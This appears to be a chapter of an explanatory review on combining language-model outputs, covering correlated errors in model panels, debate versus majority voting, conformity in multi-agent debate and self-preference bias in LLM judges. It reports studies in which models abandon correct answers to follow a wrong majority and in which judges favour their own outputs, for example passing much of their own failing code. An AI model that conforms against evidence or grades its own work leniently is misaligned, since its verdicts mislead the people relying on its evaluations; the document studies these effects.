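*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of effective votes. Kohli calls the models judges because developers use such panels to evaluate text, but in this study each model labels an item, so they act as agents. The nine models came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Several were among the strongest available in 2025, though newer models have since overtaken them.

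The questions come from three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The study used 1,000 items from each dataset, divided equally among those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

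To find out how much independence would help, Kohli estimated how often each model confuses one label with another at each of these three levels of difficulty. A simulation then drew each model's vote independently from those error rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority vote each time. This benchmark keeps each model's accuracy and typical mistakes but removes the models' further tendency, if any, to err on the same items.

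| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes, out of 9 | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Independent benchmark | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On every dataset, the nine models were equivalent to a little over two independent votes, and their majority vote scored 8 to 22 points below the benchmark. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time.

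On MNLI, the vote was wrong on 280 items, but at least one model had the right label on 229 of them. A better selection rule could in principle have corrected those 229 errors, although some of the right answers were surely lucky guesses, since there were only three labels.

Other ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating each model's error pattern without labels. Their best result, on AlphaNLI, closed about 11% of the shortfall. A method that models the correlations directly closed 21% on a further test but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. On SNLI, using only the best model would have closed 46%, but identifying that model requires labelled questions.

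The nine models still amounted to only 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes when Kohli changed the wording of the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or added randomness to the answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. All nine models received the same prompt in each test, so the results don't show whether giving each agent a different prompt would help.

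Pairs of models from different families were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same family, with averages of 0.39 and about 0.44. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. The least similar pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16. A team would therefore do better to measure the correlations than to count how many companies its models come from. Dropping Gemini from the panel raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five other models also raised it.

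There are two reasons to be cautious about the shortfall. First, the "correct" label is a popular opinion, and on 22 of the 51 items that every model missed, fewer than half the people had chosen it. Second, the benchmark depends on how one measures difficulty. Disagreement among people is a rough guide to what confuses a language model, and a finer measure would explain more of the shared errors. When Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained 13.5% of the MNLI shortfall, up from 6.8%. In the worked example, someone who knew which questions involved the misconception could explain the shared errors completely, but the majority would still be wrong on those questions. The low number of effective votes is the more reliable finding, since it was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

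### Panels of people and panels of models

People make more varied mistakes than models do. Using the human labels for the same items, Kohli estimated that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

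Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, which they also presented at the Benelux AI conference BNAIC, compared the two kinds of panel directly. People and 18 language models rated how likely it was that news headlines were real. Half the headlines were genuine, and in the other half the researchers had swapped the groups mentioned, such as men and women. To measure how similar two raters' errors were, they used

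Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁),

where N₁₁ counts the headlines both raters got right, N₀₀ those both got wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ those only one got right. Q is 0 for independent errors and 1 when one rater is never right where the other is wrong. It runs higher than the correlation φ (the worked panel has a φ of 0.30 and a Q of 0.59), so the two are not interchangeable. The average was 0.387 between people and 0.855 between models.

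Averaging the ratings of eight people raised accuracy by 6.1 points, from 55.0% to 61.1%. Averaging eight models raised it by about 4 points, from 61% to 65.2%, and using more than four models added little. The group of models was still more accurate because its members were individually better. The best simple average combined people with the strongest models and reached 67.8%, compared with 65.4% for the strongest models alone.

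Averaging did not remove shared biases. Fewer than half the models showed a significant gender bias on altered headlines, but their average did. Averaging cancels the models' individual noise, which makes a small bias that the models share easier to detect, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that averaging made the bias larger.

### When the majority is still the best guide

If agents are equally accurate and their errors are independent, no other rule based on the votes alone does better than a majority vote, because equally reliable agents deserve equal weight. Even shared errors don't always change this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a symmetric panel choosing between two options, in which all agents have accuracy α and a hidden common factor links their errors with strength ρ. The majority vote is still the best possible rule, but with unlimited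 agents its error rate falls only to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.5, the vote can never be wrong less than 23% of the time.

The panel with the shared misconception behaves the same way. When it splits three to two, the majority is right 68% of the time, and when it splits four to one, 79%. A system that has only the tally should therefore follow the majority, even though some majorities rest on a misconception. To do better, it needs other information, such as the kind of question, which agents are on each side, or their reasoning.

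Voting is also hard to beat in practice when the agents are samples of one model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested seven methods that weight answers by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark improved on plain voting by more than chance could explain.

A vote usually beats a typical member of the panel. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below their majority vote. Beating the best member is much harder. Chen formed every panel of three from 15 models, and on the difficult MMLU-Pro questions the vote averaged ten points below the panel's best member. The two weaker members can outvote the strongest, even when their errors are fairly varied.

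Variety seems to help when the members are about equally good. Chen compared panels of three different models of similar accuracy with three samples of the single best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the samples, and the mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, panels chosen for variety gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, though the reduction was mostly small, such as 0.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, came on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, but there the varied panels also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 because they more often failed to reach a majority.

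## How discussion can remove a correct minority answer

In a debate, an agent that had the right answer may give it up before anyone counts votes.

### One round of debate

In the circle puzzle, two of five agents correctly answer 4 and three answer 3. The system then sends each agent the question again, with its own last response and those of the other four. The prompt in *Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li, includes an instruction to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". All five agents revise at the same time, so none sees another's revised answer until the next round.

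Each agent whose answer is 4 now has one peer that agrees with it and three that disagree. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents in such positions switch, using five copies of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro exam questions. The table shows how often agents switched after reading their peers' reasoning, counting only agents that kept their answer when asked to reconsider it alone. The last column includes only cases where at least one peer was right.

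| Peers, out of four, with the same answer | Right agent adopts a peer's wrong answer | Wrong agent adopts a peer's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 14.8% |

Suppose one of the two agents on 4 switches to 3 and the three agents on 3 keep their answer. The split is now four to one, and the last agent on 4 has no support. In that position, 95.9% of correct agents gave up their answer. If this agent does too, the final vote is unanimous for 3, and two switches have removed the correct answer. Hao and colleagues tested only one round, so the second switch is an extrapolation.

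Wrong agents also switch to right answers. If all five agents revised independently at the rates in the table, one round would make the right answer, 4, the majority answer about 34% of the time and make the panel unanimous for the wrong answer, 3, about 7% of the time. If three agents started out right and two wrong, the panel would lose its right majority about 11% of the time. Right majorities are more common than right minorities, so the gains and losses can cancel out. If the minority is right in one split vote in four, as in He and colleagues' debates, 100 split votes would produce about nine changes from a wrong majority to a right one and eight from right to wrong.

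The actual experiment gave much the same result. Across 4,900 questions, a vote on the first answers was right 76.2% of the time. When the agents on split questions reconsidered alone, the vote's accuracy rose to 77.35%. When they read their peers' reasoning instead, it was again 77.35%, but they used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. Individual agents were more accurate on the split questions after reading peers' reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%), but the group's answer was no more accurate.

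### Persuasion and conformity

Agents in a debate sometimes change their answers for reasons other than peer influence. In the same experiment, agents who reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers on split questions. Counting every change in a debate log as an effect of the debate therefore overstates the influence of peers.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B agents in plain debates abandoned a correct minority answer for the majority's wrong one. They did so 22.5% of the time on science exam questions (ARC-C) and 51.4% of the time on competition maths (MATH-500). Agents with a wrong minority answer switched to a correct majority answer about 74% of the time on both, so the agents did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong majorities. A method that learns which peers an agent should consult and how it should revise its answer cut the rate of harmful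 switches to 14.2% on ARC-C and 18.3% on MATH-500.

A plausible argument makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 500 cases selected because the model seemed susceptible. It adopted a planted wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a single peer only stated the answer, and 87.0% of the time when the peer also gave a plausible argument for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, adopted the wrong answer less often, 20.0% and 37.2% of the time.

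An agent that gives in to the majority may keep a trace of its earlier reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models on questions that require an intermediate fact. Agents that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the fact behind their original answer, even when the researchers hid that answer from them. Hiding it also raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89% for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Removing an agent's earlier answer from its prompt to save space is therefore risky.

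A model's confidence after the discussion is a poor way to tell whether it has abandoned a right answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 at the start. The study also found that repeating a single assertion could put as much pressure on a model as a genuine majority.

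### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave a mathematical account of this pressure. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea, or *concept*, θ, and then writes a response based on it. For the circle puzzle, one concept might be "measure the path of the centre" and another "divide one circumference by the other". They also assume that, once the concept is fixed, neither the question nor the other agents' responses affect what the model writes. The chance that agent i writes a response z after reading n responses z₁, …, zₙ to a question x is then proportional to

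Σ_θ Pᵢ(z | θ) · Pᵢ(x | θ) · Pᵢ(θ) · Πⱼ Pᵢ(zⱼ | θ),

where Pᵢ denotes the probabilities under agent i's model. The first three factors describe how the agent would answer alone. The product at the end is the pull of the panel's responses, and every response multiplies it again.

Suppose a model that has seen only the question favours the right concept by odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and that each response of 4 doubles these odds while each response of 3 halves them. After three responses of 3 and two of 4, the odds are 3 × 4/8 = 1.5, or 60%. After four responses of 3 and one of 4, they are 0.375, or 27%. With fifty agents, thirty answering 3 and twenty answering 4, the odds fall to 3/1,024, or about 0.3%, although the proportions are the same as in the three-to-two split. This happens because the formula counts each response as independent evidence, even when all the responses come from copies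 of one model that tend to make the same mistake.

Estornell and Liu prove two results about large panels. If all the agents are identical, the probability that another round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero as the number of agents grows. As the number of responses that point to the same concept grows, that concept comes to determine the next response, regardless of the question or the dissenting answers. Both results hold in the limit, so they don't prove that a panel of five will always follow its majority.

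These two results don't show that the majority is wrong. To cover that case, Estornell and Liu define a *misconception*. A model has one if it rates a wrong concept as a better explanation than the true concept for more than half of the relevant questions. They prove that the expected accuracy of the final answers falls as more agents share the same misconception. In the example, a model that starts with a probability of 25% for the right concept, instead of 75%, drops to 14% after the three-to-two split.

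They propose three changes to what agents read between rounds:

- *Diversity pruning* keeps the responses that differ most from one another. In the circle puzzle, showing one response for 3 and one for 4 would remove the majority's advantage in numbers.
- *Quality pruning* keeps the responses closest in meaning to the question.
- *Misconception refutation* asks a model to list the errors in a response and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

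The pruning steps compare texts by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, but embeddings work poorly for arithmetic. With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, the three changes together raised accuracy from 63% with plain debate to 69% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 74% to 79% on high-school exam questions from MMLU. Some of the changes made results worse when used alone. The comparison includes a single model and plain debate but omits a vote on the first answers, which is an important gap.

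### How much of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li) makes that comparison with five agents on seven benchmarks, using three forms of debate. In *decentralised* debate every agent reads all the others' responses, in *sparse* debate each agent reads only some of them, and in *centralised* debate one agent merges the responses. The table shows average accuracy. For each model, the debate result comes from the form and number of rounds with the highest average.

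| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Longer debates did worse. For Qwen, decentralised debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. The vote's average lead over the two-round debate for this model comes from one benchmark of random arithmetic expressions, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that benchmark, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led the best debate by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested on two benchmarks, the vote was level with the best debate or slightly ahead. Debate beat the vote on professional medicine when the agents had different personas, by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

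Choi, Zhu and Li explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's count, then adds one to the matching count for each response it reads. Suppose an agent has 4 counts for the right answer and 6 for wrong ones, so it answers correctly 40% of the time, and it reads five responses that are each right 40% of the time. On average two of them will be right, which would leave its belief in the right answer at (4 + 2)/(10 + 5), again 40%. In a single debate, three right responses would raise that belief to 47% and one would lower it to 33%, but the average over many debates stays at 40%. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

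In this model, debate does not improve the agents' average accuracy, so the group's gain comes mainly from voting. In the experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. But the model assumes that agents only count answers. It ignores the possibility that a sound argument persuades an agent more than a bad one, which is the main reason to hold a debate.

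Average accuracy would rise if agents were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. Choi, Zhu and Li tested this by using the answer key to lock each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds of decentralised debate on formal logic, accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% without locking. Deployed systems have no answer key, so the researchers also tried two substitutes, letting agents keep answers that matched the majority or sometimes copy the majority. With these substitutes, two-round debate averaged about 76%, still just below the plain vote. Both substitutes favour the majority by design, so they are unlikely to help when the minority is right.

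### Debate on logic puzzles

Arguments should matter most where agents can check them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. Agents had to work out every role from the characters' statements. The agents, usually in teams of three, first solved the whole puzzle separately. They then discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its answer for that character after hearing the arguments. A majority vote on each role gave the final solution, and a supervising model broke ties.

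Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often, at rates of 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These lower rates show how rarely a dissenter with the right answer can win over members of a wrong majority. Such corrections were uncommon, but they had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy.

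Using stronger agents improved accuracy more than changing the debate format did. Teams of three strong models beat teams of three weak ones at every level of difficulty, and mixing different strong models helped a little more. Adding a second pass, letting the agents choose the discussion order, or showing them one another's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy.

Even so, the study is good evidence that debate can do more than a vote. On puzzles with four characters, a vote on the first answers completely solved 17.3%, compared with 69.3% after debate. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The martingale model can't account for gains of this size. But the initial vote was a weak baseline, since the average agent working alone solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, about twice as many as the vote. Some of the improvement may also come from rechecking the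 statements one by one, which an agent could do without peers.

### When debate beats a vote among judges

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, argue that debate is better than voting when the agents are judges assessing other models' answers. They use the same formula as Estornell and Liu and prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first judgements. The proof needs several assumptions:

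- The true concept makes a right answer likelier than any other concept does.
- Every agent finds the question likelier under the true concept than under any wrong one.
- No agent rules out any concept in advance.
- The agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed.
- At least one first response points to the true concept.

The second assumption excludes shared misconceptions by definition, so the theorem does not contradict the earlier result. The theorem covers panels whose members each lean towards the right reading of the question, and these are not the panels that most need help. The last assumption can also offer weak protection, since in the worked example one right response against four wrong ones left the agent at only 27%.

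The experiments covered 22 combinations of model and dataset, each with seven copies of the model and up to ten rounds of debate. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 combinations, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, did better with debate on all six datasets. Its largest gain was on LLMBar, which tests how well a model judges whether responses follow instructions, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench. Most of the differences are smaller than the reported margins of error, but Gemini's gains on every dataset suggest that capable judges can benefit from debate.

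On JudgeBench, another test for judges, the seven members of a panel tended to become either all right or all wrong within two rounds. Agreement after a debate is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Weighting peers by their record

Hao and colleagues told the 20% of agents most likely to follow their peers to think independently. This reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Agents need some indication of which peers to believe.

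In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) take that indication from past debates. After each debate, every agent stores a record of each round: the question, its previous response, a summary of the discussion, the share of agents supporting the leading answer, all the responses, and whether they were correct. When a new debate reaches a similar state, the agent retrieves some of these records and adds them to its prompt.

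To choose K records, the system first finds the 3K most similar ones. It then picks them one at a time, each time taking the record e with the highest value of

λ · sim(e, s) · r(e) − (1 − λ) · max sim(e, e′),

where s is the current state of the debate, sim measures similarity and e′ ranges over the records already chosen. The term r(e) is 1 if that debate ended with a right answer for the agent and 0 otherwise. The weight λ equals 1 − γ × consensus, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 and consensus is the share of agents behind the leading answer. When agents are divided, λ is high and the system prefers relevant debates that ended well. As agreement grows, λ falls and variety counts for more, which gives debates that ended badly a better chance of selection. Those may include cases where a similar majority was wrong.

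The agent then uses the retrieved records to estimate how reliable each peer's current position is. Peer j's score is

c = Σₖ simₖ · correctₖ / Σₖ simₖ,

where simₖ is the similarity between the peer's current response and its response in record k, and correctₖ is 1 if that earlier response was right. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right only in the second case. Its score is 0.6/2.0, or 0.30. A score below 0.45 adds a "low confidence" label to the peer's response, and a score above 0.55 adds a "high confidence" label.

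In the theory, each score becomes an exponent on that peer's factor in Estornell and Liu's product. If m agents share a misconception and each has weight α, between 0 and 1, their combined influence grows in proportion to αm instead of m. In the earlier three-to-two example, giving the three wrong agents a weight of 0.5 leaves the right concept at 81% instead of 60%. The weighting helps only if the wrong agents get the low weights. The real system also can't set exponents inside a model, so it relies on the model to respond sensibly to the labels.

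Jin and colleagues tested three agents over three rounds on four benchmarks, with separate questions for building the memory:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among samples of one model | 59.3% | 70.6% | 47.6% |
| Plain debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Debate with memory and weights | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |

The gains over plain debate are 0.9 to 3.6 points, and they are larger on questions where most agents were wrong at first. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on such questions rose from 17.6% to 29.4% in economics and from 17.4% to 27.1% in engineering. Jin and colleagues selected these questions using the first answers from plain debate, so if the new method generated new first answers, part of the improvement is due to chance.

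On questions where the initial majority was wrong, adding the weights cut the rate at which agents with the right answer switched to a wrong one from 41.0% to 25.5% in engineering and from 29.4% to 22.2% in maths. In economics the rate rose slightly, from 14.8% to 15.7%, but agents with a wrong answer recovered the right one more than twice as often.

The method requires records of how past debates turned out, based on labels, a verifier or running code. Its memory was fixed during testing and may become less useful as questions change. If the records are systematically mistaken, they could strengthen a wrong consensus.

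### Keep the first answers

A team that uses debate should save every agent's first answer and reasoning, so that correct answers remain available if agents later abandon them. On a labelled sample, it can then compare four results: the best single agent, a vote on the first answers, a vote after the agents reconsider alone, and a vote after debate. Counting the answers that change from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, between these stages shows where any gain arises. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reconsidering alone made a wrong majority answer right on 130 questions and a right one wrong on 75, a difference too large to attribute to chance (z ≈ 3.8). Exchanging arguments added no further gain, so a team with these results should have its agents reconsider alone and skip the debate.

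## Why a judge may favour answers that resemble its own

When agents disagree, a system can ask a judge to pick an answer instead of counting votes. The judge may still reject a correct minority answer, for at least three reasons. It may lack the same knowledge that the majority lacks. In the circle puzzle, for example, a judge that also compares only the two circumferences will pick 3. It may follow the vote count, if the prompt includes it. Or it may prefer text that resembles what it was trained to write, and so reject a correct answer because its style is unfamiliar.

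A more knowledgeable judge helps with the first problem and hiding the vote count helps with the second, but neither necessarily affects the third. Researchers call it *self-preference* when a judge rates its own output higher than the output deserves, and *family preference* when it does the same for related models, as a Qwen judge might for a Qwen agent. Either can arise in a panel when the judge runs on the same model as one of the agents, or on a closely related one.

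### Recognition, familiarity, style and training data

Two papers from 2024 proposed the explanations that later studies have mostly tested. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued that judges recognise their own text. The better a model was at telling its own text from other text, the more strongly it favoured its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that the cause is familiarity, with a judge favouring text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

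The usual measure of familiarity is *perplexity*. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability, given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ).

If a judge gives every token of an answer a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, as though the judge faced two equally likely tokens at each step. If each probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured an average log-probability of −0.69 for answers from a judge's own model family and −1.38 for answers from other families, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

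A judge may also favour answers that share its style. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a separate model rewrite the answers of two competing models in the same style, then measured how many more wins each model gave its own answers than outside judges gave them. When all the answers were in an "attractive" style, this excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the small Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Some of the preference remained, so style was probably not the only cause. The test also can't separate the effect of style from that of familiarity, because rewriting an answer changes how predictable it is to the judge.

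The last explanation is shared post-training data. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations, the two models' excesses were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own versions. The paper labels its baselines inconsistently, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Two models with the same training may also treat each other fairly but still favour each other's answers over a third model's. Earlier work cited in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated, which may include models from other companies.

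### When the judge's own answer really is better

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often the best. This makes the simplest measure of self-preference, how often a judge picks its own answers, nearly useless.

A judge's preference for its own answers can reflect their quality as well as bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, without names and in random order. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first, with an average rank of 1.89. Qwen3.8-27B placed its own answer above a competitor's in only 18.8% of comparisons, mostly because its answers were weak.

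The solution is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own author.

A positive value means that the author ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had positive values, averaging 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Opus was at 0.97, and even the Qwen model was at 0.32. The measure slightly overstates the bias, because other judges who move their own answers up also push the author's answer down. If every judge moved its own answer up by 1.07 places, the measured average would be 1.22.

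Ranks can also reveal a self-preference that a strict judge's raw scores hide. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra scored all answers strictly, but was stricter with other models' answers than with its own.

Awuni and colleagues made the same correction for families. Judges from four families of open models compared every pair of families' answers to 194 open-ended prompts in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own output. The table shows the share of the available support that each family's answers received, counting a tie as half a win.

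| Family that wrote the answer | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased towards their own families when compared on the same answers. Comparing only how each judge treated its own family and the others would have shown a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Human ratings of 248 of the comparisons did not account for the bias, although the two raters agreed only moderately with each other.

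Another approach is to compare the judge with a stand-in for the truth. Chen and colleagues used *gold judgments*, which combine the verdicts of three strong models from outside the comparison. Their score is

(share of wins the judge gives itself) − (share of wins the gold judgment gives it).

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The gold judgment gave it 54.5%, so Qwen preferred its own answers but, if anything, slightly underrated them. Llama gave itself 50% of the wins, more than the 45.5% it received from the gold judgment. The method depends on the gold judges having no shared bias, since it would count any such bias as a difference in quality. The gold judges agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 comparisons.

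A judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers complicates all these measurements. In the four-family study, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. If a judge picked its preferred answer with probability p regardless of order, it would change its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma's judge changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so position must often have affected its choice. Showing both orders and counting reversals as ties removes that effect, but it also hides any real family preference on those pairs.

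### Some judges are harder on themselves

Self-preference is common but not universal. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two outside judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A choice counted only if the judge made it with the answers in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, but chose a pre-selected answer in only 43.4% of equally matched pairs written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time and the pre-selected answer 42.2% of the time. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral.

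This is hard to reconcile with the medical study, in which all eight judges favoured themselves. The two studies used different models, questions and standards of quality. If the two outside judges overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself even if it judged fairly. Such errors are plausible because the outside judges' scores were only moderately correlated (0.66).

Smaller checks in other benchmarks also give mixed results. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was a stricter judge than a Qwen model for every set of answers, and the gap was widest for answers from its own relative, GPT-6 Luna. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific requests, found almost no self-preference in Grok 4.5. But its GPT-5.6 Sol judge ranked a sibling model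 second of nine, while the other two judges ranked that model fourth. Sol also had the largest bias in the medical study, so this bias may be a fairly stable trait of that model. A builder should test a particular judge before assuming it is biased or fair.

### Wrong answers that a judge passes as right

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a gold judge, because a program can check whether the output is correct. Pombal and colleagues used such tasks to test 12 models from five families. Each model wrote code for 177 programming problems, then judged whether every model's code met the requirements of 5,685 tests. The key measure was how often a judge passed code that had failed.

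| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Other families' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

A judge can be accurate overall and still miss many of its own mistakes. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it missed more than a third of its own failures.

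A judge's leniency towards its own mistakes doesn't seem to come only from those mistakes being subtle enough to fool anyone. Pombal and colleagues looked at 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. As the judge, GPT-5 passed its own failed code about 5.5 times as often as Claude's. The effect was much weaker on a second benchmark, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

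These figures may reflect a shared gap in knowledge, the first of the three failures, rather than a preference for familiar text. A model that misreads a problem when it writes code may well misread it in the same way when it checks the code, which would produce a high ratio even if the judge had no preference for its own style. Restricting the comparison to tests that both models failed doesn't rule this out, because the two programs may contain different bugs, and those in GPT-5's program are the ones it failed to avoid. The harm to a panel is the same either way, but if the cause is a shared misreading, hiding the author's name or rewriting the answer in a neutral style won't help.

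### Does familiarity explain the effect?

The best evidence for familiarity as an explanation comes from Awuni and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model that predicts a judge's support for an answer from its model family, quality, length and other features. When they added how predictable the judge found the answer, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the family effect, because some other property of an answer could make it both more predictable and more appealing. They also measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not help predict the judge's support, though it would probably miss details such as the use of lists.

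Pombal and colleagues reached a different conclusion by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the preference should disappear among outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Within the most predictable quarter of outputs on the coding tests, judges still passed their own failed outputs 1.48 times as often as those of other models. In the same quarter on the simple instructions, the ratio was 0.94, so no preference remained. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs to show whether the preference remained.

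Recognition was a better predictor in the same study. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own code and 0.72 when it didn't. This is still only a correlation. A judge may be more inclined to claim code that looks right to it, in which case the code's looking right would explain both the claim and the favourable verdict.

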